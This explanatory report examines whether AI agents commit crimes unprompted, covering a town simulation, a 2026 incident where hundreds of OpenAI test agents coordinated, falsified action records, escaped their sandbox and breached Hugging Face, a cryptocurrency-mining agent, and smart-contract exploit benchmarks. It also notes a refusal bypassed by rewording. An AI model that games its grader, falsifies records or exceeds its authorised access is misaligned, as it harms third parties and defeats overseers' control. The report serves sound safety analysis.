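The simulation made crime unusually easy to think of by giving agents ready-made tools for punching, stealing and arson, each with its own description. The description of arson called it an extreme criminal act that an agent should use only if its character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". That reads like a stage direction, which strengthens the objection that agents may only be playing a part. The main prompt also listed punching as a way to gain influence, which agents needed, before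 warning that violence was criminal.

Lemieux and Abouzeid define deviance as breaking a rule held by a particular audience, such as a user, a developer or a third party. In Emergence World, the people who banned arson also gave the agents the means to commit it. Akkil and colleagues say they included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas. That is a reasonable aim, but an agent that uses such a tool has chosen a crime from a list rather than come up with one itself.

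Even so, the differences between the towns are hard to dismiss. All the agents had the same tools and warnings, yet the Claude agents in their own town never used the criminal tools. Emergence AI ran each version several times and says the overall pattern was the same, although it reports figures from only one run of each. It has published the prompts and logs, so outsiders can check its work. It also says its findings are not causal claims about the models, although its discussion of agents learning unsafe norms sometimes implies that they are.

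### What a better experiment would vary

The first thing to change is the set of tools agents are given. One version of the town could keep the criminal tools, while another could offer only general ones, such as moving credits and editing files, so that a theft would take some planning. Researchers could also compare the present prompt with one that doesn't mention characters, revenge or social dominance. If crime disappeared in the plainer versions, the original result would mostly reflect how the designers described the town.

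Models should also swap roles between runs, so that Claude sometimes plays Flora and Gemini sometimes plays Kade. To test whether agents learn crime from those around them or are retaliating, experimenters could place some agents among criminals who leave them alone and others among criminals who attack them. If an agent started stealing without ever having been a victim, that would be much better evidence of bad influence than Kade's behavior is.

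All this requires many more runs. If ten runs of the Claude town passed without a crime, the chance of a crime in the next run could still be as high as about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. After 30 runs without a crime, the upper limit would be about 10 per cent.

These changes would test for gangs only if agents could gain more by working together than alone. Researchers could add a vault that opens only when two agents combine different skills or keys, and that holds more than either could steal alone. They could then vary whether the partners remember each other, whether they are copies of one model, and whether a contract divides the loot automatically. Adding an equally profitable lawful job for two would show whether the agents were drawn to crime or just to teamwork. The most informative result would be whether an agent chose to work again with a partner that had kept all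 the loot.

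## Have real agents broken into systems or taken resources without being told to?

AI agents broke into real companies' systems several times in 2026 without anyone telling them to. In the largest case, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They shared out the work and took instructions from one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep each one isolated. Their written reasoning shows they were trying to pass a test, not to make money.

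Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents. Most of these records were extremely long, so the researchers left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Their message counts are therefore more reliable than their descriptions of motives.

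### A test that many agents could not pass

ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must use that flaw to get a hidden code, and its instructions say that it will fail if it gets the code any other way. The test's designers estimate that in 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks, the agent cannot get the code by using the flaw. They did not intend to include impossible tasks, but it is hard to tell in advance whether an attacker can use a flaw.

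From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the test. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose protections against hacking OpenAI had switched off to measure its full ability.

The agents could all download software from one internal store, and some realised that they could leave notes for each other there. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible used the store to ask for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent that came across the messages wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents also exploited flaws in the store to escape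 the test environment and reach the internet.

Agents had done something similar in May. According to OpenAI, an agent in training needed a protein database file that it could not reach, so it left a note in the store asking other agents to upload the file. Others found such notes and added their own. On 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages, but it had trained its persistent model while agents were using the old message board. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (2026) that this training rewarded the model for using the board, because help from other agents and access to the internet raised its scores.

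That is plausible, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. The agent that started the July board seems to have worked out the idea for itself. According to its record, it created folders in the store to see what it could do with them, and realised only about seven hours later that other agents could read their names. Training may have made agents quick to use a board once they saw one, which would help explain why the July board grew so fast.

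### Cheating on a check that did not exist

Within an hour of the first message, an agent proposed a way to calculate the hidden code for any task. Another agent, which had solved its own task, soon confirmed that the method worked. OpenAI's scoring program checked only the code, so every agent on the board could then have passed by submitting a calculated code.

The agents didn't know this. They had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected a second check, in which a model would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained the code in the wrong way. Agents that had already seen their calculated code described themselves as "poisoned", because they thought that model would find the code in their records.

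They spent most of the following days trying to deceive this imaginary checker. Some tried to replace their impossible target with an easier program. Others tried to falsify the record of their actions, or to find out how the scoring worked so they could interfere with it. At least 96 of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined do contain false entries, in which an agent appears to run one command while really running another. The researchers found only small, obvious trials, but could not rule out subtler ones.

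Hugging Face became a target because it hosts data from AI tests, including other agents' attempts. The investigators used software to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 were seeking information about the scoring program or access to it, and 89 were seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. Many had several goals, and 66 also had a general interest in passwords and computers that could be useful later.

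That last figure is what instrumental convergence would predict, but the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail. They found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something interesting. Some wrongly thought that Hugging Face might be running part of the test.

### How the agents organised the work

About ten hours after the first message, the board's founder handed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and much more time left. The successor became the main organiser. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board, and agents that received them often passed parts of the work to others. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced back to the successor.

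Some agents looked for others that were near the end of their runs and recruited them to try experiments that could ruin the recruits' own attempts. In one experiment, an agent set an alarm that would report to the board when the scoring program read its answer. The alarm could go off only after the agent had submitted its work and stopped running, so that agent would learn nothing from it.

The threat of losing future business can't explain this kind of help, because an agent about to shut down has no future business to lose. One explanation is that "poisoned" agents thought they would fail anyway. An agent with a lot of time left hesitated over an alarm experiment, then decided that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". But others thought they were giving something up. One agent promised to join a risky experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. It wrote that its gut was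 against throwing away its remaining time, but it apparently agreed after another agent pressed it to keep its word.

Not every agent gave in. The agent that invented the alarm set a more ambitious version for itself, but removed it minutes before submitting its answer. It had estimated a risk of more than 10 per cent to its own task, and thought the experiment would help only in the remaining 5 per cent of cases. No other agent seems to have punished it for backing out.

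The agents also made rules for sharing equipment. An agent could "own" a file or a connection, tell others to wait, or veto a plan. When the owner of one shared file disappeared, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and took over. The owner later returned and thanked that agent. The rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when nobody replied. Another expressed fury in its reasoning because someone had overwritten its work after it had told everyone to wait.

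On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign important messages with private keys, much as the owner of a cryptocurrency wallet signs payments. At least 19 agents published the matching public keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. Signing partly solves the problem of agents being unable to prove who they are, though at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

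### The attack

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face logins that users had accidentally exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to read files inside Hugging Face's systems. Another agent repeated the method and shared it, and hundreds of agents abandoned other projects to join in.

More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents then established on the board took part. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents may have followed each other, as people do in a riot, or they may simply have reacted alike because they were copies of one model.

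The 90 per cent is a share of the agents that had found the board, mostly while looking for ways to cheat. Many thousands of others took the same test and never appeared on it, so the figure doesn't show that nine out of ten agents will join a crime when they hear of one.

The agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator powers over several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They copied private test data and four private collections of code. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the attack.

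The agents gained very little, because they were trying to find out how OpenAI's scoring program worked and could not learn much about it from Hugging Face. They harmed Hugging Face, which had to rebuild part of its systems, and the users whose logins they had used.

### Did any of them object?

One agent refused to take part because it decided that another agent was doing something malicious. A second agent obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It held back because of the "huge ethical risks", but kept using stolen logins.

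The agents could be selective about what they considered wrong. One found access to an email account and asked the board whether to email a researcher to request private data. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed the email used the same name as the one that had found the stolen logins.

Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did. None of the agents whose records they studied tried to alert a human. Between three and six considered it, and some decided it wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it. The second reason is weak, because agents that could consider emailing a researcher for data could presumably have emailed Hugging Face a warning.

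Patel writes that the Mafia would envy the agents' "level of omertà", or code of silence. Unlike a mafioso, who knows he could go to the police, most of the agents do not seem to have thought about telling anyone. In their reasoning, they often planned how to get past automatic security checks but wrote very little about hiding from people, which makes a deliberate conspiracy against humans less likely. But they kept as quiet as conspirators would have, so this offers Hugging Face little reassurance.

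### How it ended

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators' software had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. Nobody has established why, but Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down, because the agents had not expected to run out of time together.

Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Some noticed their logins had stopped working and reported it to the board. One decided the service was probably overloaded and waited for it to recover.

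Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had informed law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face logins among files that OpenAI's agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins because of the break-in, and the companies realised they might be investigating the same attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

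OpenAI's staff could have stopped the agents earlier. On 27 June they traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the software store as a message board, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop it. When testing resumed on 7 July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not understand the board's significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed warnings.

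The alarm that finally led OpenAI to the agents came on 19 July and was unrelated to Hugging Face. By then, agents had taken control of some of OpenAI's own research computers. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and used keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store. Patel considers this the most alarming part and suggests that the agents might even have copied the model itself. An OpenAI researcher replied that the computers the agents took over were separate from those with access to the model. The independent investigation covered events only up to 13 July, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of what happened afterwards.

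### A gang or a group of test-takers?

The agents clearly divided the work. They had organisers, recruiters, specialists and volunteers, even though nearly all of them ran on the same model.

The agents were less persistent than a human gang. Most of the activity took place within five days, and many of the agents disappeared halfway through. But agents passed on their work before they stopped, and later groups could use it. Patel describes the boards from May to July as three successive "civilizations". The term fits in that the groups' notes outlasted them, but it is too grand for groups that were mostly trying to pass tests.

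It is harder to say whether the agents had an illegal aim. Using other people's logins to break into a company is a crime when a person does it, and many of the agents knew it was outside their task. But their aim was to cheat on a test, which breaks OpenAI's rules rather than the law.

The agents had almost no way to enforce agreements with one another. They could issue vetoes, check signatures and pressure reluctant volunteers, but an agent that ignored all this seems to have faced no penalty. By this definition, the group was not a criminal gang.

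The agents may have lacked enforcement because they didn't need any. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of agents living off the work of others, and very little explicit trade. Agents mostly gave away what they found, even though each had its own task to pass. One reason may be that OpenAI had trained most of them to cooperate. Another is that they were sharing information. An agent can share a stolen login or a method of cheating with a thousand others and still have it, but if it gives away stolen money, it has less left. The agents' sharing in July is therefore weak evidence that they would share cryptocurrency without robbing each other.

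Some people think the group had the rough structure of a criminal organisation. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and thinks it may be the last. In her interview with Dwarkesh Patel, she says that dozens to hundreds of agents worked on each of the larger projects and built on one another's results. Some of these agents had solvable tasks, so they had less reason to cheat. A group that can organise research, collect passwords and replace its leaders could use the same skills for fraud.

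Others think the agents were only trying to pass a test. A commenter on a copy of Cotra's post suggested that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating and hiding information were useful for that. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's account of the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The same article suggested that the models may not have thought they were cheating, but the independent investigation, published a month later, found that many agents wrote that they were cheating or going beyond what the user had authorised.

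The evidence supports the commenter's explanation of why the agents acted as they did. Nothing in the two reports suggests that they wanted wealth or a lasting organisation. But Cotra's concern remains. If wanting to pass a test can lead 700 agents to attack another company, a more profitable goal might do the same. We don't know whether the agents would keep cooperating once they had something valuable to divide.

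### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

An agent called ROME took computing resources. Researchers affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, trained it to carry out tasks on a computer. *Let It Flow* (2025), their paper on the model, describes how a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from their training servers. Some of it looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn coins by doing calculations for a blockchain.

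The researchers first suspected an outside intruder or a badly configured network. They then compared the warnings with their training logs and found that the traffic appeared when the agent was running programs. ROME had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used some of the processors provided for its training to mine cryptocurrency. It hadn't been told to do either. The researchers lost computing power and paid higher bills, but they don't say how much the agent mined or whether anyone received the coins.

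ROME's mining is closer to Yampolskiy's prediction than the attack on Hugging Face was, because mining produces money, but it is much weaker evidence of the agent's goal. During this kind of training, an agent tries many actions, including some that don't improve its score, so ROME might have started mining without any plan to use the proceeds. The researchers treat the mining as a side effect of training an agent to use tools. Showing that ROME was seeking money would require evidence that it knew where the coins were going and intended to spend them.

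### Tests that reached the wrong companies

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, in incidents going back to April. The tests were hacking exercises, but nobody had asked the models to attack those organisations. Models from Meta and Google also breached companies in misconfigured tests.

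A model that attacks a real company because it mistakes it for a practice target is different from what happened at Hugging Face, where many agents knew that the company was not part of their task. The distinction makes no difference to the company attacked, and it depends on what the model really believed, which is doubtful in the case of Mythos 5.

The UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, so at least 84 per cent of the runs had none. This is more useful than a list of incidents, from which we can't work out a rate. But the runs were cybersecurity tests, so we can't infer from them how often an agent that books flights will break the rules.

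Wijk and colleagues point out that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, citing the Institute's account of its tests. This makes it less likely that the July board resulted only from how OpenAI had trained one model.

### What this means for ordinary users

Nearly all of these cases come from tests or training. An exception is an AI assistant in Australia that hacked a booking system for fitness classes. The harm was much smaller than at Hugging Face, but the case is more relevant to people who use agents for everyday errands.

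Such incidents are probably less common in ordinary use. OpenAI had removed protections that its customers' agents normally have, and Wijk and colleagues think these would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack. Few customers ask an agent to hack anything or let it run for days, and even fewer run thousands of agents that can find each other through a shared store.

But people often give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, such as finding a document that is no longer online. The trouble at OpenAI began with tasks like these rather than with hacking tests. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but OpenAI had blocked its internet access. The agent tried to get around the restriction and failed. Five days later, another agent used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face login to search for a missing protein file.

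We are also more likely to hear about incidents in tests than in ordinary use. AI companies keep detailed records of their tests and employ people to look for suspicious activity, yet OpenAI took 11 days to discover what the agents on the July board were doing. Someone who asks an assistant to book a class may only see that the booking went through. The small number of reported cases from ordinary use is therefore only weak evidence that such cases are rare.

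Whether the behaviour is likely to happen again depends on what caused it. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate whether particular training runs encouraged it, and whether a developer's planned changes would fix the cause. If the board grew mainly because OpenAI had rewarded agents for using an earlier one, better training could prevent a repeat. But if persistent agents tend to look for accomplices whenever a task is impossible, any company running many of them on a shared system could have the same problem.

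## Could agents steal cryptocurrency on their own?

AI agents can steal cryptocurrency in simulations, and in one test the stolen funds were worth slightly more than the search cost. No published case shows an agent stealing from strangers on a live blockchain without a person directing it. The largest real thefts, including one that cost the exchange Binance about $6.3 billion in October 2026, began with people deceiving employees.

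In the experiments on this question, researchers told the agent to attack something, so the results measure whether an agent can steal without help, not whether it would steal without being told to.

### Three ways to take the money

The rules of a smart contract are often public, so a thief can look for a mistake in them and use it to withdraw other people's funds. This kind of theft is well suited to an AI agent. It takes skill in reading code and the patience to check thousands of contracts. The thief doesn't need an identity or an accomplice, and can rehearse on a private copy of the blockchain.

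A thief can also obtain a private key or an employee's login and sign a payment as the owner would. Using a key left in a public file takes little skill. But companies that hold billions guard their keys, so the thief has to learn which employees have access to them, break into those employees' computers and stay unnoticed, perhaps for weeks.

The remaining way is to persuade someone to send the money or approve the payment. This requires a believable identity, sometimes with a face and a voice, and a story that holds up over many conversations. Large thefts often start with the thief using deception to get a login.

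### How well do agents attack smart contracts?

Researchers can test agents safely by copying a blockchain, as it stood just before a real theft, onto their own computer. The agent attacks the copy, and a program checks whether the attack made a profit.

Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, built a system called A1 and ran it with six language models on 36 contracts that thieves had robbed since 2021. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project Anthropic published in December 2025, collected 405 robbed contracts in a test called SCONE-bench. OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm built a test from 117 flaws that auditors had found (*Introducing EVMbench*, 2026). Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, tried five agents on 22 thefts that happened after the release of every model they used. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CyberChainBench*,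 collected 541 past thefts and tested attacks on 200 of them.

| Test | What the agents attacked | Result | Simulated take |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 36 past thefts | At least one model succeeded in 26 | $9.33 million |
| SCONE-bench, all cases | 405 past thefts | At least one of ten models succeeded in 207 | $550.1 million |
| SCONE-bench, recent cases | 34 thefts from after the models' training data ended | At least one of three models succeeded in 19 | Up to $4.6 million |
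| EVMbench | Flaws from past audits | The best agent scored 71.0% | None reported |
| Peng and colleagues | 22 thefts from 2026 | No success in 110 pairings of agent and theft | None |
| CyberChainBench | 200 past thefts | The best agent made 43.7% of the original thief's profit, on average | $57.4 million |

People already knew about all of these flaws. The agents usually had to rediscover them, but Huang and colleagues told their agents which part of the contract was faulty and what kind of fault it had.

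A model may also have read about a famous theft during training. Gervais and Zhou checked for this by deleting the working parts of some contracts and asking the models to find the flaw. In most cases they couldn't, which suggests that they solved the original task by reasoning. One exception was a contract called Uranium, where three models confidently named the flaw in code that was no longer there. Uranium accounts for $8.59 million of A1's $9.33 million, so over 90 per cent of the total came from a case that the models may have remembered.

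A single contract also accounts for most of the money taken in the recent SCONE-bench cases. Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.7 million, $3.5 million of it from one token. Xiao and colleagues report that the agents' simulated revenue doubled every 1.3 months over a year, but that trend could easily change because it depends on one or two lucky finds. The share of recent flaws that agents could exploit is a more reliable measure, and it rose from 2 to 56 per cent in the same year.

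Opus 4.5 succeeded in 13 of 20 recent SCONE-bench cases, while every agent failed in the test by Peng and colleagues, probably because SCONE-bench gave agents more help. It provided the contract's code and balances, a million units of the blockchain's currency, and up to eight tries at each contract. Peng and colleagues made agents look up the state of the blockchain and assemble the funds for the attack themselves, without hints. Their best agent still detected 65 per cent of the flaws, so finding flaws was easier than exploiting them.

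Park and Gleason reached the same conclusion in *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, which tested an agent on 20 past thefts in which the attackers had manipulated a price. The article appeared on the site of Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in cryptocurrency companies. The agent, running on GPT-5.4, at first succeeded in 10 of the 20 cases, but it had looked up the real thief's transactions and worked from those. Once the researchers cut off access to later records, it succeeded in two. It succeeded in 14 when they gave it guidance based on the answers to all 20 cases.

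In every failed attempt, the agent had found the flaw but couldn't profit from it. Sometimes it had the right plan but dropped it because it underestimated how much the plan would earn. When the researchers lowered the profit that counted as success from $10,000 to $100, the agent tried harder and succeeded more often.

Another weakness of the scores is that EVMbench includes at least four "high severity" flaws that nobody could exploit in practice, according to a review by the security company OpenZeppelin (2026). However, current agents probably do better than the table suggests, because all these results come from models that were available by June 2026 and progress on EVMbench was fast. GPT-5 scored 33.3 per cent, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 per cent about six months later.

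### What does a search earn?

A thief doesn't know in advance which contracts have flaws, and has to pay for searching all of them. The expected profit from each contract is

pV − c

where p is the chance that the search finds a usable flaw, V is the sum the thief can then take, and c is the cost of searching one contract. The tests on past thefts can't tell us p, because the researchers chose contracts that they knew were flawed.

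Xiao and colleagues therefore ran two agents on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, again in simulation. Each agent found two new flaws, worth $3,694 together. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, which gives

- p = 2 / 2,849, or about 0.07 per cent
- V = $3,694 / 2, or $1,847
- c = $3,476 / 2,849, or $1.22

The expected revenue was therefore about $1.30 per contract, and the expected profit about 8 cents. The total profit from the search was $218, before paying anyone to build or supervise the agent.

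Xiao and colleagues conclude that profitable autonomous theft is technically feasible. The result supports this, but two finds are too few to establish how profitable it is. If the researchers repeated the search many times on similar contracts, the average number of flaws found per search could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 7. At $1,847 per flaw, the average take would be between about $450 and $13,300.

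An agent also couldn't get rich by repeating this search. The researchers began with 9.4 million contracts created over six months on one blockchain. They kept only those that issued a token, had public code, had traded in the previous month and had at least $1,000 available on exchanges. Most of the others had no public code or held too little money to be worth robbing. To earn more, a thief would have to search older contracts or other blockchains.

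Cheaper models would help a thief more than a larger search would. Halving the cost would have raised the profit from $218 to $1,956. Xiao and colleagues expect costs to fall a lot, because attackers can learn to skip unpromising contracts and because newer models need less computing for each success.

Among the past thefts that Huang and colleagues collected, the median theft brought in $49,000, but the average was $2.1 million because a few were enormous. Finding two flaws that would yield little money is therefore weak evidence about the chance of finding one that would yield a lot. Xiao and colleagues found that complicated attacks did not bring in more money than simple ones. The amount stolen depended mainly on how much money the contract held, so an agent that can only exploit simple flaws might still steal a large sum.

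### Rivals and defenders

Other people were looking at the same contracts. Four days after the agents found one of the two flaws, a real thief independently found it and took about $1,000. If the thief had found it first, the agents would have had only the second contract to exploit, worth about $2,500, and GPT-5's search would have lost almost $1,000. While the researchers were arranging to rescue the money in the second contract, an anonymous outsider withdrew it and returned it to its owners.

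This competition limits what any one thief can earn. Suppose n equally good searchers check the same contracts and each has the same chance of being first. Each can then expect to earn pV/n − c, which falls to zero when n equals pV/c. In the GPT-5 search, pV was $1.30 and c was $1.22, so a single searcher would have made money on average, but two would both have lost money.

Gervais and Zhou use a similar calculation to argue that AI favours attackers. They suppose that one contract in a thousand has a usable flaw, and that an attacker and a defender each pay $3 to check a contract and each get to the flaw first half the time. The attacker takes everything in the contract, so he breaks even if a flawed contract holds $6,000. The defender reports the flaw for a 10 per cent reward, so he breaks even only if it holds $60,000.

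This describes outsiders who hunt for rewards. A contract's owner has a different incentive, because the owner could lose the full sum an attacker would gain. The owner can also run the check before any money goes in, when there is no race against attackers. On the same assumptions, an owner whose contract will hold $6,000 faces an expected loss of $6, and the check costs $3.

But owners also have trouble protecting their contracts. The best agent that Peng and colleagues tested detected 47.5 per cent of the flaws in EVMbench, so a contract may be unsafe even if an agent finds nothing wrong. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) points out that an attacker needs only one flaw that works, while defenders have to check every warning by hand. Owners also can't change many contracts after publishing them, and only 153 of the 541 in *CyberChainBench* allowed upgrades. Even when repair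 was possible, agents were worse at it than at attacking, and repairs by the agent that was best at attacking worked in 23.4 per cent of cases.

It can also be hard to warn developers about a flaw. Xiao and colleagues got no reply from the developers of one flawed contract and found no way to contact the developer of the other.

Some old contracts still hold money that thieves can steal. In early 2026 a thief took $26 million from a contract belonging to a project called Truebit by exploiting a flaw that was almost five years old. According to Protos' *Legacy DeFi platforms lose $27M as hacking spree continues into 2026* (2026), automated programs then copied the attack. A series of thefts from other forgotten contracts has led to speculation that thieves are using AI to search old code, but nobody has confirmed it.

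### The largest real thefts

The contract thefts in *CyberChainBench* brought the original thieves about $1.1 billion over six years. The two largest known cryptocurrency thefts took far more, and both began when thieves deceived employees. These tests don't include that kind of deception. Gervais and Zhou left out thefts that depended on secret keys, and Xiao and colleagues excluded stolen keys and deception as beyond their agent's abilities.

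In February 2025 hackers stole $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. Yaffe-Bellany and Volz, in *Cyber Heist*, report that North Korean hackers tricked the chief executive, Ben Zhou, into approving what looked like a routine transaction. *Prompt to Pwn* (2025) reports that his approval let them replace the contract that guarded the wallet. The security company Immunefi estimated that the whole industry had lost as much to hackers in the previous year, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

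The theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, was four times as large. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises the initial report Binance published on 3 November 2026. In June, an engineer who worked on the company's wallets downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software, while trying to install an AI coding tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's passwords, but the attackers had already learned the engineer's role and who else was on the team.

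In September someone contacted another engineer through a job-hunting site. According to HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* (the figure seems to be in Australian dollars), the engineer first spoke by video to a supposed human resources representative, then on a chat app to the chief executive of a company that did not exist. He downloaded a coding assignment containing malicious software that gave the attackers control of his work computer.

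On 20 October the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's own AI tools to take over the computers of two wallet engineers. Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026) reports that nine days later they combined one engineer's stolen login with the other's computer. This let them run a program inside Binance and reach the system that signs payments. They don't seem to have needed copies of the private keys, because Binance's system signed the payments for them.

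On the evening of 29 October, the attackers took 233 million XRP, a widely traded cryptocurrency, from five wallets in four minutes. They also took about 18,270 bitcoins and large amounts of other coins. Fakti's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* (2026) reports that a feature of the Ethereum blockchain let them keep moving funds after Binance had stopped withdrawals. The last transfer went through shortly before midnight, almost four hours after the first.

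The analytics firms Chainalysis and TRM Labs soon blamed North Korea. When asked about this on 30 October, Donald Trump said, "We don't know." The next day, the FBI attributed the theft to North Korean hackers, as part of a campaign it calls TraderTraitor. On 2 November, Kim Jong-un's sister called the accusation a "grave political provocation". The attribution fits the methods, which North Korean hackers have used before, but other criminals could copy them. The press accounts do not describe the FBI's evidence.

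The profit formula helps explain why thieves would spend five months on one company. Binance says it blocked 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. If we count these as failed attempts by the same group, about one attempt in 58 succeeded. Even if the thieves end up with only the $2.4 billion that TRM Labs says they moved out of reach, each attempt would have been worth about $41 million on average, compared with the $1.30 an agent could expect from each contract in the GPT-5 search.

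### What did AI do in the Binance theft?

Binance said in its report that AI played a part in the theft, but it left out the most important details. In June, the bait was an AI coding tool that the engineer wanted. The attackers didn't need to use AI themselves for this, since any popular program would have worked as bait.

The internal AI tool that the attackers used on 20 October is more significant. Binance has not explained what the tool was or how the attackers used it. Press accounts describe different results, which could both be true. The Block reports that the tool helped the attackers take control of two engineers' computers, while NDTV Profit's *Binance Hack* reports that it led them to the permission they needed to run their own program.

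Many companies give internal assistants access to files and systems to speed up employees' work. An intruder who takes over an employee's computer may be able to use that access too. If that happened at Binance, the tool worked much like a stolen login with too much access. The attackers may instead have given the tool a broad goal and let it work out the steps, which would be more troubling, but nothing in the published accounts establishes this.

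Binance's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, also listed AI techniques among the attackers' methods, without saying which ones. Eswar Prasad, a Cornell University economist, told Yaffe-Bellany and Volz that AI was "undoubtedly turbocharging" hackers' ability to find flaws. He was speaking about cryptocurrency theft in general, whereas the Binance attackers got in through the company's employees.

If the FBI is right, people chose the target and directed the theft for money, and AI helped at one stage or perhaps several. That makes the theft good evidence that an AI tool with wide access inside a company can help whoever gets control of it, but not that agents will rob exchanges by themselves.

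### Keeping the money

The thieves had to move the stolen funds before others could freeze or intercept them. Circle and Tether, which issue the largest stablecoins, were among the companies that froze funds. An early estimate put the frozen total at $3 billion. Binance's report later put the amount frozen or intercepted at about $2.85 billion, around 45 per cent of what the thieves took.

The $2.4 billion that TRM Labs described as "beyond any issuer's reach" is roughly another 38 per cent. The estimates come from different days and sources, so the remaining $1 billion or so may not be a separate sum. By 31 October Binance had replaced 98 per cent of the missing assets with its own funds. Fakti calls these assets "recovered", but replacing them did not take anything back from the thieves.

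Laundering means hiding where money came from so that the thief can spend it. Because payments on a blockchain are public, thieves try to make the trail long and confusing. After the Binance theft, Chainalysis saw thousands of transactions in a short time, in patterns it had not seen before, and concluded that the attackers were using automation. An ordinary program can send thousands of payments, so automation doesn't show that an AI agent was making decisions.

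Automation helps a thief move coins before they can be frozen, and it gives investigators more work. But a thief who wants ordinary money still has to find an exchange or a buyer willing to take coins that investigators are watching, and such a buyer would probably want a discount.

If r is the share of the loot that the thief can eventually use, the expected profit becomes

prV − c

The Binance thieves could lose more than half of what they took and still be extremely rich. GPT-5's search would have broken even only if the thief kept 94 per cent, so a laundering fee of more than 6 per cent would have turned the profit into a loss. Thieves who take small sums from smart contracts do have the advantage that they can hold their profit in the blockchain's own currency, such as ether, which no issuer can freeze. The agents in SCONE-bench were required to finish with their profit in that form.

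### What has an agent actually done?

An agent with a wallet could probably carry out a small theft from a smart contract on its own today. It can search the contract's code for a flaw, build an attack, test it on a copy of the blockchain, and sign the real transaction. The attack might fail if a rival moved first or the contract's balance changed, but agents have already shown all the necessary abilities in simulation.

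It is less clear whether an agent would do this without being asked. GPT-5.4 sometimes refused to work when Park and Gleason used the word "exploit", but refused much less often once they reworded the request and explained its purpose. A human thief could do the same, so such refusals would do little to stop one. They might do more to prevent a crime that nobody ordered, since nobody would be there to reword the request, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face show that they can't be relied on.

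The same GPT-5.4 agent also broke a restriction without being told to. When it could not read one contract, it found a way to move its copy of the blockchain forward in time and studied the real theft. It then returned the copy to its original date and wrote its own attack. It was cheating on a test, and no money was involved. ROME, the agent that mined cryptocurrency on its developers' processors, came closer to obtaining coins without being asked, but it did not take them from anyone's wallet.

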